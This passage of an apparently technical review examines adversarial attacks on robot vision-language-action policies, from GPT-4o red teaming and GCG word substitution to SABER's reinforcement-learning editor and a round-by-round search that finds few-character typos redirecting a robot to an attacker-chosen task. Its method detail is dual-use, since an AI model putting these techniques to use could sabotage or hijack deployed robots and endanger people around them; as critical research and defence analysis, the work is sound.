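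$$\delta_K\ \le\ L_u\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\alpha^{K-1-k}\,\varepsilon_k$$

For example, let $L_u = 1$ and $\alpha = 1.1$, with ten queries and a mismatch of 0.01 each time. The mismatches contribute as follows:

| Query | Mismatch | Weight | Contribution to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.01 | 1.1⁹ ≈ 2.36 | 0.024 |
| Fourth | 0.01 | 1.1⁶ ≈ 1.77 | 0.018 |
| Seventh | 0.01 | 1.1³ ≈ 1.33 | 0.013 |
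| Tenth | 0.01 | 1 | 0.010 |
| All ten | 0.10 | | 0.159 |

Ten mismatches of 0.01 add up to 0.10, but the limit is about 0.16 because earlier mismatches have more time to grow. The first contributes 2.36 times as much as the last, and the first five contribute 62% of the total.

If $\alpha$ is below 1, the rollouts tend to come back together. With $\alpha = 0.9$, the same ten mismatches give a limit of only about 0.065, and the last mismatch contributes the most. A robot that corrects its own small errors can therefore tolerate a slightly wrong action near the start.

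The bound shows when an edit must be harmless. Suppose the task succeeds whenever the final state is within 0.2 of the original one. With $\alpha = 1.1$, the edit moves the final state by at most 0.159, so the task must still succeed. If the tolerance is 0.1, the bound no longer guarantees success, but the robot may still succeed because the bound describes the worst case.

The limit becomes useless over long rollouts. With $\alpha = 1.1$ and the same mismatch at each of 75 queries, it is about 127, which rules out nothing. The derivation also assumes that small differences always have limited effects, which is a poor fit for grasping, where a few millimetres can determine whether the gripper picks up the bowl.

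### At which steps does language matter?

The mismatch varies from query to query. In their study of how the influence of language changes over a rollout, Dong and colleagues translated the LIBERO instructions into nine other languages. A translation changes every word, so it is a much larger edit than a synonym, but it leaves the scene and the task the same. This table shows success rates in per cent, with ranges covering the nine translations.

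| Suite | OpenVLA-OFT, English | OpenVLA-OFT, translated | π0.5, English | π0.5, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.6 | 49.2–64.0 | 97.8 | 67.8–75.4 |
| Object | 98.4 | 73.2–97.8 | 98.8 | 67.8–80.8 |
| Goal | 97.9 | 6.4–15.2 | 97.6 | 11.4–16.8 |
| Long | 94.5 | 65.0–84.4 | 93.4 | 70.8–77.6 |

On Goal, success falls to roughly what a policy would achieve by picking one of the ten tasks at random. One would expect this if the policy has learned ten English labels and can't match the translated sentence to any of them. On Object, French and Spanish instructions barely affect OpenVLA-OFT, but Arabic ones lower its success by 25.2 points, even though it barely depends on the instruction there. Unfamiliar text can evidently disturb its movements without giving it a different task.

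To see when this happens, Dong and colleagues compared the policies' internal vectors for the English and translated instructions at each step. The vectors differed most in certain parts of the rollout. Within a task, these parts were largely the same for all nine languages, which suggests that they depend more on what the robot is doing than on the particular words.

Their comparison of how strongly the action responds to text and to images needs only the English instruction. For the predicted action $a_t$ at step $t$, it is the ratio

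$$r_t=\frac{\text{average of }\lVert\partial a_t/\partial x\rVert\text{ over text vectors}}{\text{average of }\lVert\partial a_t/\partial x\rVert\text{ over image vectors}}$$

The ratio divides the average response for text by the average response for images, with a tiny constant added to the denominator to avoid division by zero. If the average response is 0.6 for text and 0.2 for images, the ratio is 3, and the step is sensitive to language. If the responses are 0.1 and 0.5, the ratio is 0.2, and the image matters more. Translation tended to change the internal vectors most at steps with high ratios.

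The ratio only approximates the effect of replacing a word, because it describes tiny changes in a vector and replacing a word is a larger change. Wulff and Cangelosi found that a gradient-based estimate failed for π0.5, one of the two policies in the multilingual study. The ratio is more credible because its peaks roughly match the steps at which real translations had the largest internal effects, but this match doesn't show that a changed word at those steps makes the robot fail.

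Puthumanaillam and colleagues also found stretches of a rollout in which π0.5's actions for the original task and the attacker's task differed strongly. If an edit takes effect only late in the rollout, for example once the robot is carrying the bowl, the mismatch has less time to grow, but the robot has fewer queries left to correct it.

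## How are damaging edits found automatically?

Programs that search for damaging edits repeatedly generate a new wording, give it to the frozen policy, measure how badly the robot does, and use the result to choose what to try next. The programs described here carry out untargeted attacks, in which any failure counts. They differ in where they get new wordings and in whether they use the policy's gradients or only the robot's behavior. Most score the robot on the original task, so their results depend on whether the new wording still describes that task.

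Automatic searches for damaging edits began in language processing, where researchers have long made text classifiers give wrong answers by changing a few characters or words. HotFlip used a classifier's gradients to decide which character to change, and later methods searched for word substitutions. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Reinforced Instruction Attacker for Robust Vision-Language Navigation*, applied the idea to a program that follows written directions through images of real houses. At each step, their attacker replaced one object or place name with another from the same directions. They trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when the navigator stopped far from its target. In unfamiliar houses, the navigator's success rate fell only from 48.0% to 46.6%. The attack did more harm when the directions came from a dialogue, where progress towards the goal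 fell from 3.88 to 1.95 metres. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a replaced word changes the meaning locally but argue that it barely affects the intention of a long instruction, an argument that is much weaker for a six-word command to a robot arm.

### Asking a model for difficult instructions

One way to find damaging wordings is to ask a vision-language model to write them. Karnik, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models*, built a procedure around this request. Red teaming means testing a system by deliberately looking for ways to make it fail. The procedure has four steps:

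1. Show GPT-4o an image of the scene with a short task name, such as "open drawer", and ask for instructions that a user might give but that would challenge the robot.
2. Collect five sets of instructions and keep the most varied set.
3. Run each instruction in simulation from several starting positions.
4. Add the instructions that failed to the request as examples, then repeat.

The goal is to find $N$ instructions that minimise

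$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} R(\pi,c_i)-\text{Div}(\{c_1,\dots,c_N\})$$

where $R(\pi,c_i)$ is the robot's success with instruction $c_i$ and Div measures how varied the set is. Every instruction must also be feasible, meaning that it describes a task the robot has learned and can do in the current scene. GPT-4o doesn't solve this problem exactly. The failed examples only make further failures more likely, and choosing among five sets only encourages variety.

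Karnik and colleagues first tested 3D-Diffuser, a policy with about 200 million parameters, on two simulated benchmarks. On CALVIN, its success rate was about 90% with the benchmark's own instructions, 66.9% when GPT-4o rephrased them, and 53% with instructions from the red-teaming procedure. On RLBench, it fell from 79% to 3%. They suspect the policy was more fragile on RLBench because the training instructions there came from templates, while people wrote CALVIN's, about 15 per task. The instructions that GPT-4o refined against 3D-Diffuser also lowered the success rate of GR-1, a policy that was not queried during the search.

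They then asked OpenVLA to pick up a Coke can in SIMPLER. Success fell from 76.0% with the standard instruction to 30.8% with the new ones. These came from the first round of requests, before any feedback from the robot, so asking GPT-4o for challenging instructions was enough to cause this drop.

The procedure relies on GPT-4o to keep the instructions feasible, but some didn't ask for the scored task. "Use your gripper to gently grasp the can" counted as a failure for OpenVLA, but it doesn't ask the robot to lift the can. For a CALVIN task that involves pushing something into a drawer, the instruction with the lowest success rate asked the robot to find the drawer and open it fully. Other examples are clearer evidence of fragility. The robot succeeded 57.9% of the time when told to "Grab the crimson cube and raise it", and 9.5% of the time when asked to find a light and "suppress its glow".

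Karnik and colleagues also looked for physical harm. When they asked 3D-Diffuser to rotate a blue object by ten degrees and keep it in place, the robot knocked objects off the table. They present this as an example and do not report how often this happens, but it shows that a harmless request can cause damage that a success score would not record.

Reinforcement learning can make such a search more effective, but it often leads to mode collapse, where the attacker finds one trick and repeats it. *Uncovering Linguistic Fragility in Vision-Language-Action Models via Diversity-Aware Red Teaming* (Tong, He and colleagues, 2026) presents DAERT, an attacker designed to avoid this. In tests on π0 and OpenVLA, they report that DAERT's instructions lowered the average success rate from 93.33% to 5.85%.

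According to Failure First's summary of the same title, a secondary source, DAERT keeps its instructions varied by valuing the beginning of a sentence by the average result of its possible continuations, instead of by the best one. Suppose that one opening causes a failure in one of ten continuations, and another in six of ten. Scoring by the best continuation would rate them equally. Averaging gives them values of 0.1 and 0.6, so DAERT favours the second opening, which leads to many different failures.

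DAERT makes large edits to instructions. In one example from the summary, a 10-word request to put milk in a basket becomes 29 words, with added conditions about the carton's orientation and the other objects on the floor. Promptfoo's catalogue entry on the same attack, *Diverse VLA Linguistic Fragility*, gives a similar example with a bowl. A robot may fail on such a sentence because of its length, unfamiliar words or the new conditions. According to Failure First, DAERT rejects sentences whose similarity to the original falls below 0.6 and allows up to 50 words, far more than a normal LIBERO command has. The summary also says that Tong and colleagues left out π0.5 because it often succeeded even when the instruction asked for no action. The 5.85% therefore describes only policies that depend on their instructions.

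*Red-Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation for Robust Robot Policies* (Srikanth, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses quality-diversity search, which keeps the best candidate in each of many categories and so produces a collection of different failures. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026) applies the same approach to the robot's surroundings instead of its instructions.

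### Following the gradient

An attacker with access to the policy's weights can use gradients to choose which word to change. Words are discrete, so the attacker can't shift them slightly in a harmful direction, as they could with the pixels of an image. Greedy coordinate gradient search (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023 to attack chatbots, instead uses the gradient to estimate which replacements would raise a chosen loss most. It then runs the model on a selection of them, keeps the best one and repeats.

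Yan and colleagues adapt GCG for the word substitutions in VLA-Fool. Their loss measures how far the predicted action is from the correct one. Each round first finds the position $i^*$ where the loss responds most strongly to the token's vector $e_i$, then tries replacements $c$ there:

$$i^*=\arg\max_i\lVert\nabla_{e_i}\mathcal{L}\rVert,\qquad c^*=\arg\max_c\ \mathcal{L}\big(M(I,T_{i^*\to c})\big)$$

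$M$ is the policy, $I$ is the image and $T_{i^*\to c}$ is the instruction with the new word in place. Suppose the gradient has length 0.2 at "put", 0.5 at "bowl" and 0.9 at "stove". The search picks "stove" because the gradient is longest there, runs the policy once for each permitted replacement and keeps the one that changes the action most.

The permitted replacements include words with vectors similar to the original word's, words suggested by a language model, and words that produce one kind of semantic edit. Yan and colleagues run a separate search for each of four kinds: referential ambiguity (such as "it" in place of an object's name), changed attributes, blurred scope (such as "near" in place of "between"), and negation or comparison (such as "second smallest" in place of "smallest").

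They tested a fine-tuned OpenVLA in simulation and counted every failed rollout as a successful attack. They give no failure rates for the unedited instructions, so the first row of the table comes from the standard OpenVLA scores published by Kim, Finn and Liang and is an approximate baseline. All values are failure rates in per cent.

| Text given to OpenVLA | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
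| Training instruction | 15.3 | 11.6 | 20.8 | 46.3 |
| Unrestricted GCG | 73.8 | 80.0 | 88.1 | 75.0 |
| Referential ambiguity | 50.0 | 83.3 | 88.1 | 75.0 |
| Changed attribute | 33.3 | 83.3 | 54.8 | 54.2 |
| Blurred scope | 40.5 | 43.3 | 36.7 | 50.0 |
| Negation or comparison | 36.7 | 46.7 | 45.2 | 75.0 |
| Random code added at the end | 69.1 | 76.7 | 100.0 | 83.3 |
| Misleading sentence added at the start | 23.8 | 63.3 | 33.3 | 41.5 |

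The 50.0% failure rate on LIBERO-Long is only slightly higher than OpenVLA's failure rate there with the training instruction. The misleading sentence at the start had no visible effect on Long. The percentages are also uncertain, since most are multiples of 1/42, 1/30 or 1/24, which suggests only a few dozen rollouts for each.

The time limit is another problem. Yan and colleagues allowed at most 200 control steps per rollout, but in the SABER experiments, rollouts on Long with unedited instructions averaged 355 steps. A limit of 200 should therefore make many Long tasks fail regardless of the wording. Yet half the Long rollouts with blurred scope succeeded, so the limit may not have applied to that suite.

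The strongest text attack added random code to the end of the instruction, without using gradients. It caused failures in 82.3% of rollouts on average, compared with 79.2% for unrestricted GCG, which does use them. Access to the policy's weights therefore gave no clear advantage over adding random code, at least when any failure counted and the text didn't have to look like an ordinary command.

Restricting GCG to the four kinds of semantic edit made it less damaging on average. Yan and colleagues found that, on LIBERO-Spatial, attacks succeeded more often when the edited text was less similar to the original. This could be because the wording was unfamiliar or because the edits changed the task. In one of their examples, an edit negated "the middle drawer", and the robot failed to find any drawer. The original task was to open the middle drawer, so a robot that obeyed the negation would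 also have failed the test. An example of scope blurring is better evidence of fragility. The edit used a synonym to describe the bowl's position on the stove, and the arm moved above the stove but closed on empty air.

### Training an agent to edit instructions

Wu and colleagues use reinforcement learning to train SABER's editing agent, so that it can work on new tasks. The agent's tools for changing characters, words and clauses each work in two stages. For a word edit, the "find" stage returns the instruction as a numbered list of tokens. The agent chooses a token, a type of edit and any replacement text, and the "apply" stage makes the change. The agent can do this up to four times per episode and change at most 200 characters.

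SABER never uses the VLA policy's gradients. For each training episode, Wu and colleagues first run the policy with the original instruction and save the result. The agent then edits the instruction, the same policy runs again with the new text, and a program compares the two rollouts. The reward is

$$R=R_O-\lambda P_{\text{stealth}}$$

$R_O$ measures progress towards one of three objectives. When the objective is task failure, $R_O$ is 1 if the robot succeeded with the original instruction and failed with the edited one, and 0 otherwise. When the objective is a longer action sequence, $R_O$ grows with the number of extra steps. When the objective is constraint violations, it grows with additional collisions, excessive force, movements beyond a joint's limits and abnormally large actions. The stealth penalty $P_{\text{stealth}}$ grows with the number of tool calls and changed characters,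 and $\lambda$ sets its weight. An agent that changes nothing receives a fixed negative reward.

The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares several attempts at the same scenario. Here is an invented example for the task-failure objective, with $\lambda = 0.5$.

| Attempt | Robot fails | Stealth penalty | Reward | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.1 | 0.95 | +0.60 |
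| B | yes | 0.6 | 0.70 | +0.35 |
| C | no | 0.1 | −0.05 | −0.40 |
| D | no | 0.4 | −0.20 | −0.55 |

The average reward is 0.35. Training makes the choices in A and B more likely and those in C and D less likely. A gets the largest boost because it caused a failure with a smaller edit. If all four attempts earned the same reward, the agent would learn nothing from the comparison.

That is a problem for an untrained agent, which seldom finds a useful edit. Wu and colleagues therefore began by training a language model with 3 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to imitate examples of tool use from GPT-5 mini. Reinforcement learning came second. With both stages, the attacker lowered success by 16.7 points, compared with 8.7 points without the imitation stage. (The paper's text puts the difference at 5.8 points, but its table gives 8.0.)

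Each objective had its own agent, trained against π0.5 on the first seven tasks of each LIBERO suite. The tests used the other three tasks in each suite, with π0.5 and five policies not used in training. Unlike a search that tries many wordings on its target, the trained agent applies what it has learned to an unfamiliar task and, in most of the tests, an unfamiliar policy.

### What SABER's results show

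The table averages the results over the six policies. A ratio of 1 means no change, and each objective has its own agent.

| Suite | Success before (%) | Success after (%) | Loss (points) | Length ratio | Violation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 95.6 | 86.7 | 8.9 | 1.95 | 1.06 |
| Object | 97.8 | 88.9 | 8.9 | 1.44 | 0.99 |
| Goal | 100.0 | 51.1 | 48.9 | 2.56 | 2.59 |
| Long | 82.2 | 66.7 | 15.5 | 1.15 | 1.39 |
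| All | 93.9 | 73.3 | 20.6 | 1.55 | 1.33 |

LIBERO-Goal, the suite where policies most need the instruction, accounts for about 60% of the total drop in success rate. The overall drop of 20.6 points therefore depends heavily on the mix of suites.

On Goal, SABER lowered π0.5's success rate by 46.7 points, while the ordinary paraphrases in LIBERO-Para lowered it by 26.2. X-VLA lost 33.3 points under SABER and 35.7 under LIBERO-Para, so SABER did no more damage to it than paraphrases that weren't selected to cause failure. The comparison is rough because SABER used only three Goal tasks and 15 rollouts per policy, and its edits usually changed much less text than a full paraphrase.

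**Size of the edits.** The failure agent changed 13 characters on average, the violation agent 64 and the lengthening agent 122. Wu and colleagues describe the attacks as small and plausible edits. The typical failure edit is small, but the average lengthening edit changed nearly five times as many characters as there are in "put the bowl on the stove".

The average 55% increase in the length of action sequences could come from detours or from failed tasks. A robot that normally finishes in 100 steps will use all 300 if it fails in a rollout with a 300-step limit. If it fails half the time and otherwise behaves normally, its average length doubles. Wu and colleagues report average lengths without separating successful rollouts from failed ones. In the most extreme case, GR00T N1.5 on Spatial, the average rose from 134 steps to 515, which could mean very slow completion or many rollouts that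 never finished. Showing that an edit makes a robot inefficient would require comparing lengths only in rollouts that complete the task.

The policies averaged 618 constraint violations per episode even with the original instructions. Clean episodes in the lengthening experiment averaged 184 steps, so this is roughly three violations per step. The count must include many minor events, so a 33% increase doesn't mean that dangerous collisions rose by a third. The count is also a total per episode, so a robot that keeps moving for longer can accumulate more violations without moving more roughly. Measuring violations per step would separate these effects.

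The increase was also uneven. Overall, violations barely rose on Spatial and did not rise on Object, where they increased for three policies and decreased for the other three. On Spatial, InternVLA-M1's average fell from 476 to 130 under an attack meant to increase it. Wu and colleagues suggest that an edited instruction can sometimes lead to safer behaviour, but the robot may also have stalled and touched less.

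**The benefit of training.** Wu and colleagues compared SABER with GPT-5 mini, which used the same tools without reinforcement learning. GPT-5 mini lowered success by 14.5 points and SABER by 16.7. Their ratios were almost equal for length (1.37 and 1.38) and violations (1.25 and 1.27). SABER's numbers match its results on π0.5, so the comparison appears to cover only that policy. The 2.2-point difference in success amounts to little more than one extra failure in 60 rollouts.

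Training made the attacker more efficient. SABER changed 76 characters on average across the three objectives, compared with 169 for GPT-5 mini, and made 21% fewer tool calls. Early in training it often inserted whole clauses, but later it relied mostly on word edits. SABER had started by imitating GPT-5 mini, so the main achievement of training was to get a small model to do about the same damage with less text. A comparison with random edits of the same size would show how much of that damage requires a skilled attacker.

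### Did the edits keep the meaning?

Wu and colleagues report no test of whether SABER's edits preserved the task, and the reward doesn't require them to. If the agent changes "stove" to "plate" and the robot obeys, the agent receives the full reward for causing a failure, minus a small stealth penalty. Training can therefore favour edits that change the task.

This matters most on LIBERO-Goal, where the robot could perform other tasks with the other objects in the scene. The failure agent changed an average of 10.3 characters there, enough to replace a noun, and it mostly used word edits after training. Some of the 48.9-point loss could therefore come from robots that followed a changed instruction correctly. To find out how much, people would need to read the edited instructions without seeing the results, and the experimenters would need to record which task the robot carried out.

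The same uncertainty affects the results for two policies that produce intermediate reasoning or plans before acting. DeepThinkVLA lost 66.7 points on Goal and InternVLA-M1 lost 53.3, the two largest losses of the six. Across all suites, they lost 25.0 and 20.0 points, within the range of 15.0 to 26.7 for the other four. These results show no sign of the benefit one might expect from reasoning or planning first, such as noticing a misspelling or working out what an odd phrase means.

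Reasoning therefore gave no visible protection against SABER. The results don't show that reasoning made the policies more fragile, because the Goal losses come from only 15 rollouts per policy and the six policies differ in much more than whether they reason. If some edits changed the task, a policy that read its instruction more carefully could score worse because it would be more likely to carry out the new request. To find out whether reasoning helps, researchers could test the same policy with and without it, using edits that people have confirmed leave the task unchanged.

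## Can a small edit steer the robot to a chosen wrong outcome?

In simulation, an automatic search has found edits of a few characters that make robots complete a task the attacker chose. Nearly all the evidence comes from one study, which shows that such an edit usually exists for a particular episode but doesn't test whether the same edit works in other simulated episodes.

An attacker who wants to steer a robot might aim for one chosen action in response to one image, such as a movement to the left. It is harder to keep the arm moving left as the images change, and harder still to make the robot complete a different task. To put a bowl on a plate, for example, the arm has to reach, grasp, lift, carry and release at the right moments. The SABER agents that Wu and colleagues trained don't attempt any of this, since they only try to cause failures, delays or violations.

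### Holding one action

Jones, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Robotic Vision Language Action Models*, made OpenVLA produce actions they had chosen and keep producing them. According to Puthumanaillam and colleagues, the method uses GCG, a gradient search first developed to attack chatbots, to build a suffix. The attacker adds the suffix to the instruction once, before the episode starts, and its effect can last for many steps as the camera images change.

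OpenVLA is a convenient target for GCG because it outputs actions as tokens. An attacker can pick the seven tokens for a movement and search for text that makes them more likely, much as the original attack searched for text that made a chatbot's compliant reply more likely.

Such suffixes are neither small nor natural. GCG can put almost any token in any position, so the result usually looks like a string of unrelated word fragments and symbols, which anyone reading the command would notice. Making the arm keep moving left could be dangerous, but it doesn't make the robot carry out a task the attacker chose, such as putting the bowl on the plate.

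### Why recorded images are a poor test

Suppose an attacker records the images from a normal rollout, in which the robot puts the bowl on the stove, and then looks for a typo in the instruction that shifts the policy's predicted actions on those images towards the plate. When the robot runs with the best typo, the gripper may start to move towards the plate. The camera images will then show the gripper in positions that never appeared in the recording. The typo was scored only on the recorded images, so its score doesn't measure what the policy will do from these new positions.

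This problem also affects attacks that change the camera image instead of the text. *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared four altered versions of the camera input in one scene. Three were optimised on recorded images and the fourth on images from its own rollouts. The first three matched the attacker's desired actions more closely on the recorded images, but only the fourth succeeded when the robot ran.

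Puthumanaillam and colleagues solve the problem for text with an idea from DAgger, a method for training robots by imitation. In DAgger, the learner acts, an expert gives the correct action for each situation the learner reached, and these examples are added to the training data. The attack uses the same loop, but it keeps the policy frozen and improves only the choice of text.

### Reference actions from the same policy

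The search requires an action that would help put the bowl on the plate from any position the robot reaches. The researchers get these actions from the policy under attack. For each saved image, they query the policy with "put the bowl on the stove" and again with "put the bowl on the plate", and use the two action chunks as references. The plate instruction is used only in the search and never appears in the final attack.

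They then query the policy with a candidate edit and measure how far its chunk $A'$ is from each reference:

$$d_{\text{plate}}=\frac{D(A',A_{\text{plate}})}{D(A_{\text{stove}},A_{\text{plate}})},\qquad d_{\text{stove}}=\frac{D(A',A_{\text{stove}})}{D(A_{\text{stove}},A_{\text{plate}})}$$

$D$ is the squared distance between two chunks, averaged over the actions that the robot will execute. Dividing by the distance between the references makes different moments comparable. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) The score for a candidate on one image is

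$$\max\{0,\ d_{\text{plate}}-d_{\text{stove}}+0.05\}+0.5\,d_{\text{plate}}+0.02\,C$$

where $C$ is the edit distance, and lower scores are better. The first term penalises an edit unless its action is closer to the plate reference than to the stove reference by a small margin. The second rewards closeness to the plate reference, and the third favours small edits.

In an invented example with one sideways movement, the stove reference is 0 centimetres, the plate reference is 4 centimetres, and each edit changes one character.

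| Predicted movement (cm) | $d_{\text{plate}}$ | $d_{\text{stove}}$ | First term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| 12 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 2.02 |

The 3-centimetre movement scores best. The 12-centimetre movement avoids the first penalty because it is closer to the plate reference than to the stove reference, but it overshoots so badly that the second term rules it out.

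The actual search takes a weighted average of this score over all the saved images, with more weight on images from early in a rollout and on images where the two references differ strongly. While the robot reaches for the bowl, the references may be nearly identical, so those images give little information about where the bowl will end up.

### The search, round by round

The search begins with two rollouts, one for each plain instruction. It saves the images and computes both reference chunks for each. It then repeats these steps for up to eight rounds:

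1. Generate up to 512 edits, including typos, swapped letters, extra spaces, punctuation, lookalike characters and short harmless additions. Some are variations on edits that did well in earlier rounds.
2. Discard every edit that fails the command-preserving constraint, which requires the text to stay close to the original command and not mention the target.
3. Score the rest on the saved images.
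4. Run up to 16 of them as complete rollouts. To keep the selection varied, the search takes candidates from several rankings, including one that lists the best edit of each type.
5. If no edit succeeds, add the images from up to four of these rollouts to the saved set, with reference chunks for each, and start the next round.

Failed rollouts are useful in the last step because they show where the edits take the robot. An edit that gets the bowl halfway to the plate produces images of that position, and the next round can favour edits that work from there.

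An edit succeeds if it passes the text checks, the bowl ends up on the plate and the original task is incomplete. The search then undoes parts of the edit one at a time, keeping each reversal if the edit still succeeds in a new rollout. This finds a short edit, though not necessarily the shortest.

The researchers compared the full search with simpler versions on π0.5 and LIBERO-Goal:

| Search method | Attack success (%) |
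|---|---|
| Random edits | 11.7 |
| Recorded images only | 54.8 |
| Plate reference only, with new images added | 71.6 |
| Both references, no new images added | 79.3 |
| Full search | 95.1 |

Adding images from the edited rollouts raised success by about 16 points, and comparing each action with the stove reference as well as the plate reference raised it by about 24. The second and fourth rows both use two references and add no new images, and the paper doesn't explain how they differ. Presumably, the fourth still uses rollouts to choose among candidates.

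Puthumanaillam and colleagues report that the search takes 41.6 policy queries per successful attack, which is harder to believe. Under their own rules, π0.5 needs six queries to label one image, with three samples for each reference, so 41.6 queries would label only about seven images before the search scored any edits. The true number of queries under those rules must be far higher.

### Results in simulation

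Puthumanaillam and colleagues tested nine policies on the four LIBERO suites. They included MolmoAct, an open policy designed to reason about space; Octo, an earlier policy that generates actions by diffusion; π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs tokens; and VLA-0, which writes its actions as numbers in ordinary text.

The first column of percentages shows how often a policy completed the attacker's task when directly told to. The attack success rate covers only episodes in which the policy could complete both tasks with plain instructions.

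| Policy | Direct request (%) | Attack success (%) | Characters changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 91.7 | 97.5 | 2.6 |
| GR00T-N1 | 92.6 | 96.8 | 2.5 |
| π0-FAST | 82.9 | 95.6 | 2.4 |
| SmolVLA | 85.4 | 94.7 | 3.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.8 | 93.9 | 3.8 |
| MolmoAct | 82.1 | 93.4 | 3.1 |
| OpenVLA | 69.4 | 91.8 | 3.7 |
| Octo | 70.8 | 88.6 | 4.2 |
| VLA-0 | 91.9 | 82.8 | 5.4 |

Seven of the nine attack success rates are above 90%, and none of the methods for generating actions prevented the attack. VLA-0 was the most resistant and needed the largest edits. It combines eight predictions for each action, which might reduce the effect of a typo, but no experiment tests this explanation.

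The edit sizes that the paper calls medians are almost certainly means. A median of whole numbers must be whole or end in .5, and the published values equal the averages of the four suites' mean edit sizes.

Most of the robots that failed the original task completed the attacker's task instead. For π0.5, 98.4% of the attacked rollouts failed the original task, and 97.5% met all the conditions for a successful attack. The search rejects edits that only cause failure and keeps looking, so these results don't mean that a typo that causes a failure will usually make the robot do another specific task.

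The researchers also replayed the images from an attacked π0.5 rollout and compared the policy's actions with the two references. The actions were closer to the attacker's task for most of the rollout, not just at the first step, especially when the two tasks called for different movements.

### How much do the success rates show?

The restriction to feasible episodes matters most for the weaker policies. When told directly to do the attacker's task, OpenVLA completed it in only 69.4% of cases. Even if it could also do the original task in all of those cases, the attack would have redirected it in at most about 64% of all cases. The same limit for π0.5 is about 89%.

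The search and the final test also use the same episode, with the objects starting in the same places and a fixed seed for policies that use random noise. With eight rounds of 16 rollouts, the search has up to 128 chances to find an edit that works, and it counts as a success if a single rollout succeeds.

Some of those successes could be accidents of one starting position. If each of 128 edits independently had a 3% chance of redirecting the robot by luck, at least one would succeed 98% of the time, but that edit would usually fail in a new episode. Luck is unlikely to explain all of the successes, because random edits succeeded in only 11.7% of episodes, though the paper doesn't specify how many rollouts the random search was allowed.

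Testing each successful edit from new starting positions and with new random seeds would show whether it reliably steers the robot to the chosen outcome. Puthumanaillam and colleagues report no such test in simulation. They also didn't test whether edits found on one policy work on another, so an attacker can't assume that a typo found on OpenVLA will redirect π0.5.

The search also requires reading the policy's predicted actions and restarting the same scene many times, which someone who can only type commands into a deployed robot can't do. An attacker with a copy of the policy and a similar set-up might manage it.

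There was also no test with random typos of the same length as the successful edits. The random search used edits that passed the same text checks but didn't match the successful edits in length. Other studies don't provide this comparison either. Li and colleagues tested typos on OpenVLA but scored only the original task, so their result doesn't show how often an accidental typo makes the robot complete a different one.

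The LIBERO-Object figures are hard to reconcile with earlier results from other groups. Puthumanaillam and colleagues report that π0.5 completed the attacker's task on that suite 96.8% of the time when asked for it directly, and GR00T 96.1%. When Jiang and colleagues asked π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 for another visible object there, the robots went for it in at most 13% of rollouts. The GR00T comparison is closely matched because Puthumanaillam and colleagues also used an N1.7 checkpoint, although they label it GR00T-N1 in their tables.

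Results for OpenVLA-OFT also conflict. Its success rate fell almost to zero when Fei and colleagues asked for a different object, but the redirection study reports 97.2% success for direct requests on LIBERO-Object. Different target tasks or fine-tuned versions might explain part of the gap, but the redirection study doesn't list the targets for each suite, so readers can't check this.

LIBERO-Goal doesn't have this problem. Policies have to use the instruction there, so it is plausible that a corrupted word could select the wrong task. Attack success there ranged from 83.1% for VLA-0 to 97.9% for π0.5, and these are the most credible of the simulated results. (The comparison of search methods gives 95.1% for the same policy and suite, a small difference that the paper leaves unexplained.)

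The success rates for unedited instructions were probably copied from earlier work. For OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT, they match the scores published by Kim, Finn and Liang to the decimal on all four suites. The rates listed for π0.5 match the same team's scores for π0, a different policy, so the two were probably mixed up. The paper describes these rates as measurements of its own frozen policies, but new runs would be very unlikely to reproduce so many earlier numbers exactly.

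The attack success rates may still be correct, but this makes independent replication more important. No other group appears to have published a replication.

### The same approach with altered images

The closest independent evidence comes from Ye and colleagues, who cite the text attack but don't repeat it. Their method, TRACO, alters the camera images and leaves the instruction unchanged. It queries the frozen policy with the attacker's instruction to get the target actions for the situations the robot reaches. Unlike the text search, TRACO needs the policy's weights and gradients.

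TRACO tests its attack on new scene layouts, which the text study does not do. For each pair of tasks, Ye and colleagues built the attack on ten layouts and tested it on ten others. With a faint change to the whole image, five policies completed the attacker's task in 85.2% of rollouts on the original layouts and 75.9% on the new ones. An attack that used only recorded target rollouts achieved 46.9% and 43.2%. These results show that a redirection attack can carry over to new layouts, and they support the idea that an attack should learn from the rollouts it produces.

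A typo might not carry over to other layouts as well as an altered image does. An attacker can adjust many thousands of values in an image until the attack works on ten layouts at once, but a six-word command has room for only a few changes.

Even the image attacks rarely worked on a policy other than the one they were made for. Ye and colleagues made patches, which are small altered areas of the image, for a policy called InstructVLA, then tested them on a variant that skips the intermediate reasoning and also receives the robot's joint positions. The patches redirected the variant in at most 12.0% of rollouts.

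The wording of the instruction could matter too. The strongest patch attack on InstructVLA worked in 72.8% of rollouts with the original instruction but in 19.6% with paraphrases. The success rate of the whole-image attack on the other five policies fell only from 85.2% to 81.2%.

A simplified version of TRACO succeeded 58.4% of the time when it used only images from the latest round, compared with 36.4% when it also used images from earlier rounds. This suggests that the text search could also improve by discarding older images. It keeps many of them, including some of situations that its current edits may no longer produce, but nobody has tested whether discarding them would help.

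### Tests on real arms

Puthumanaillam and colleagues also tried their edits on an SO-100, a small tabletop arm. They fine-tuned π0.5, SmolVLA and GR00T-N1 on 20 tasks, giving each policy 50 demonstrations but only one instruction per task. They then searched for edits on the arm itself, with fewer rollouts than in simulation.

Each policy had 15 trials per task with the original instruction, 15 with a direct request for the attacker's task and 15 with the edited instruction. All 20 tasks would give 300 trials per policy for each type of instruction, but the results include only tasks in which both the original instruction and the direct request worked.

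Between trials, an operator moved the objects by up to about 3 centimetres and turned them by up to about 15 degrees, so the same edit had to work from slightly different starting positions. In that respect, this test is more demanding than the simulated one. The person who labelled the outcomes saw the final state of the scene but not the history of the search.

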